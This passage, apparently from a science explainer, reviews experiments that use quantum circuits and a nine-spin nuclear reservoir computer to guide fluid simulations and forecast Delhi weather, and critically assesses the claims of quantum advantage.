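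Only the third test used a real quantum processor, a superconducting machine from the company IQM, to train the circuit. It modelled a cross-section of turbulent flow through a channel. The network's flow kept realistic swirls for 1,000 steps with guidance but became almost motionless without it. Two leading types of neural network for fluids also drifted away from the right behaviour. A classical model of the statistics came close to the quantum one at large scales, but it needed more than 120,000 adjustable numbers, compared with the circuit's 240, and the flow it guided gradually stopped moving.

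Wang and colleagues call this a practical quantum advantage in memory, though they accept that classical methods may match it. The case for an advantage is weak at 15 qubits, which have 32,768 possible outcomes. A classical computer can store all their probabilities in about 130 kilobytes and can also simulate the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did for the first two flows. Their results are better evidence that long-run statistics help a neural network than that those statistics must come from a quantum computer.

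In *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues extend the method so that one quantum model covers a range of conditions. They trained it on Lorenz's system at five values of the constant r and tested it at 96 others. Its statistics were 57% closer to the truth than those of a classical network of similar size. For a two-dimensional fluid, guidance from such a model reduced a forecasting network's mean squared error by 66% over 318 steps.

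This model is also small enough for a classical computer. It has 2,976 adjustable parameters, more than the 1,280 probabilities it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues also built a version that uses measurements from an optical chip. On Lorenz's system, this version's error was nearly nine times the first model's and almost four times the classical network's.

### Nine spins and the weather in Delhi

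Of these experiments, only the Chinese work that People's Daily Online reported in August 2026 forecast real weather. Hou, Hua and colleagues predicted daily temperature and humidity in Delhi with nine atomic nuclei in a molecule of crotonic acid (*High-Accuracy Temporal Prediction via Experimental Quantum Reservoir Computing in Correlated Spins*, 2025). The nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and each one's *spin* serves as a qubit.

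In *reservoir computing*, a fixed physical system transforms the input, and training adjusts only how its responses are combined. Hou and colleagues used interacting spins as the physical system. For each day, radio pulses rotated the spins by angles that depended on the temperature and humidity, and the spins then interacted for 0.03 seconds. The researchers extracted 653 numbers from the signal. They used 600 days of data to fit a weighted sum of these numbers to the later weather, and another 600 days to test it.

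Loading is easy here because each day supplies only two numbers. Readout is easier too, because the signal is already an average over the vast number of identical molecules in the sample. But measuring disturbs the spins, so Hou and colleagues still had to restart the experiment for every reading and replay the data from earlier days.

Hou and colleagues compared the nine-spin device with *echo state networks*, a classical form of reservoir computing, with 500 to 10,000 nodes. For temperature, the spins did about as well as a 1,000-node network, and somewhat better for forecasts further ahead. The spins beat the 10,000-node network on temperature only after the researchers replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible classical method. The same change did not significantly help the echo state networks. For humidity, the spins roughly matched the 10,000-node network.

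This is a good result for such a small device, but it does not show that the forecasts are better than a weather service's. Their score, R², compares their errors with those of a forecast that always gives the average over the whole test period. Delhi is much hotter in June than in January, so a forecast that followed only the normal seasonal cycle (climatology) would also score well for temperature. Comparing the forecasts with climatology instead would remove that advantage. The task also does not require a quantum computer. A laptop can simulate the nine spins, because a full description of them takes only 4⁹, or 262,144, numbers.

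Better processing of local data could still improve forecasts for a city over the next few days. It cannot extend them past the predictability horizon, because two numbers a day from Delhi contain little information about a storm 1,000 km away. Hou and colleagues write that the rapid growth of errors in a chaotic atmosphere limits forecasts more than one day ahead.
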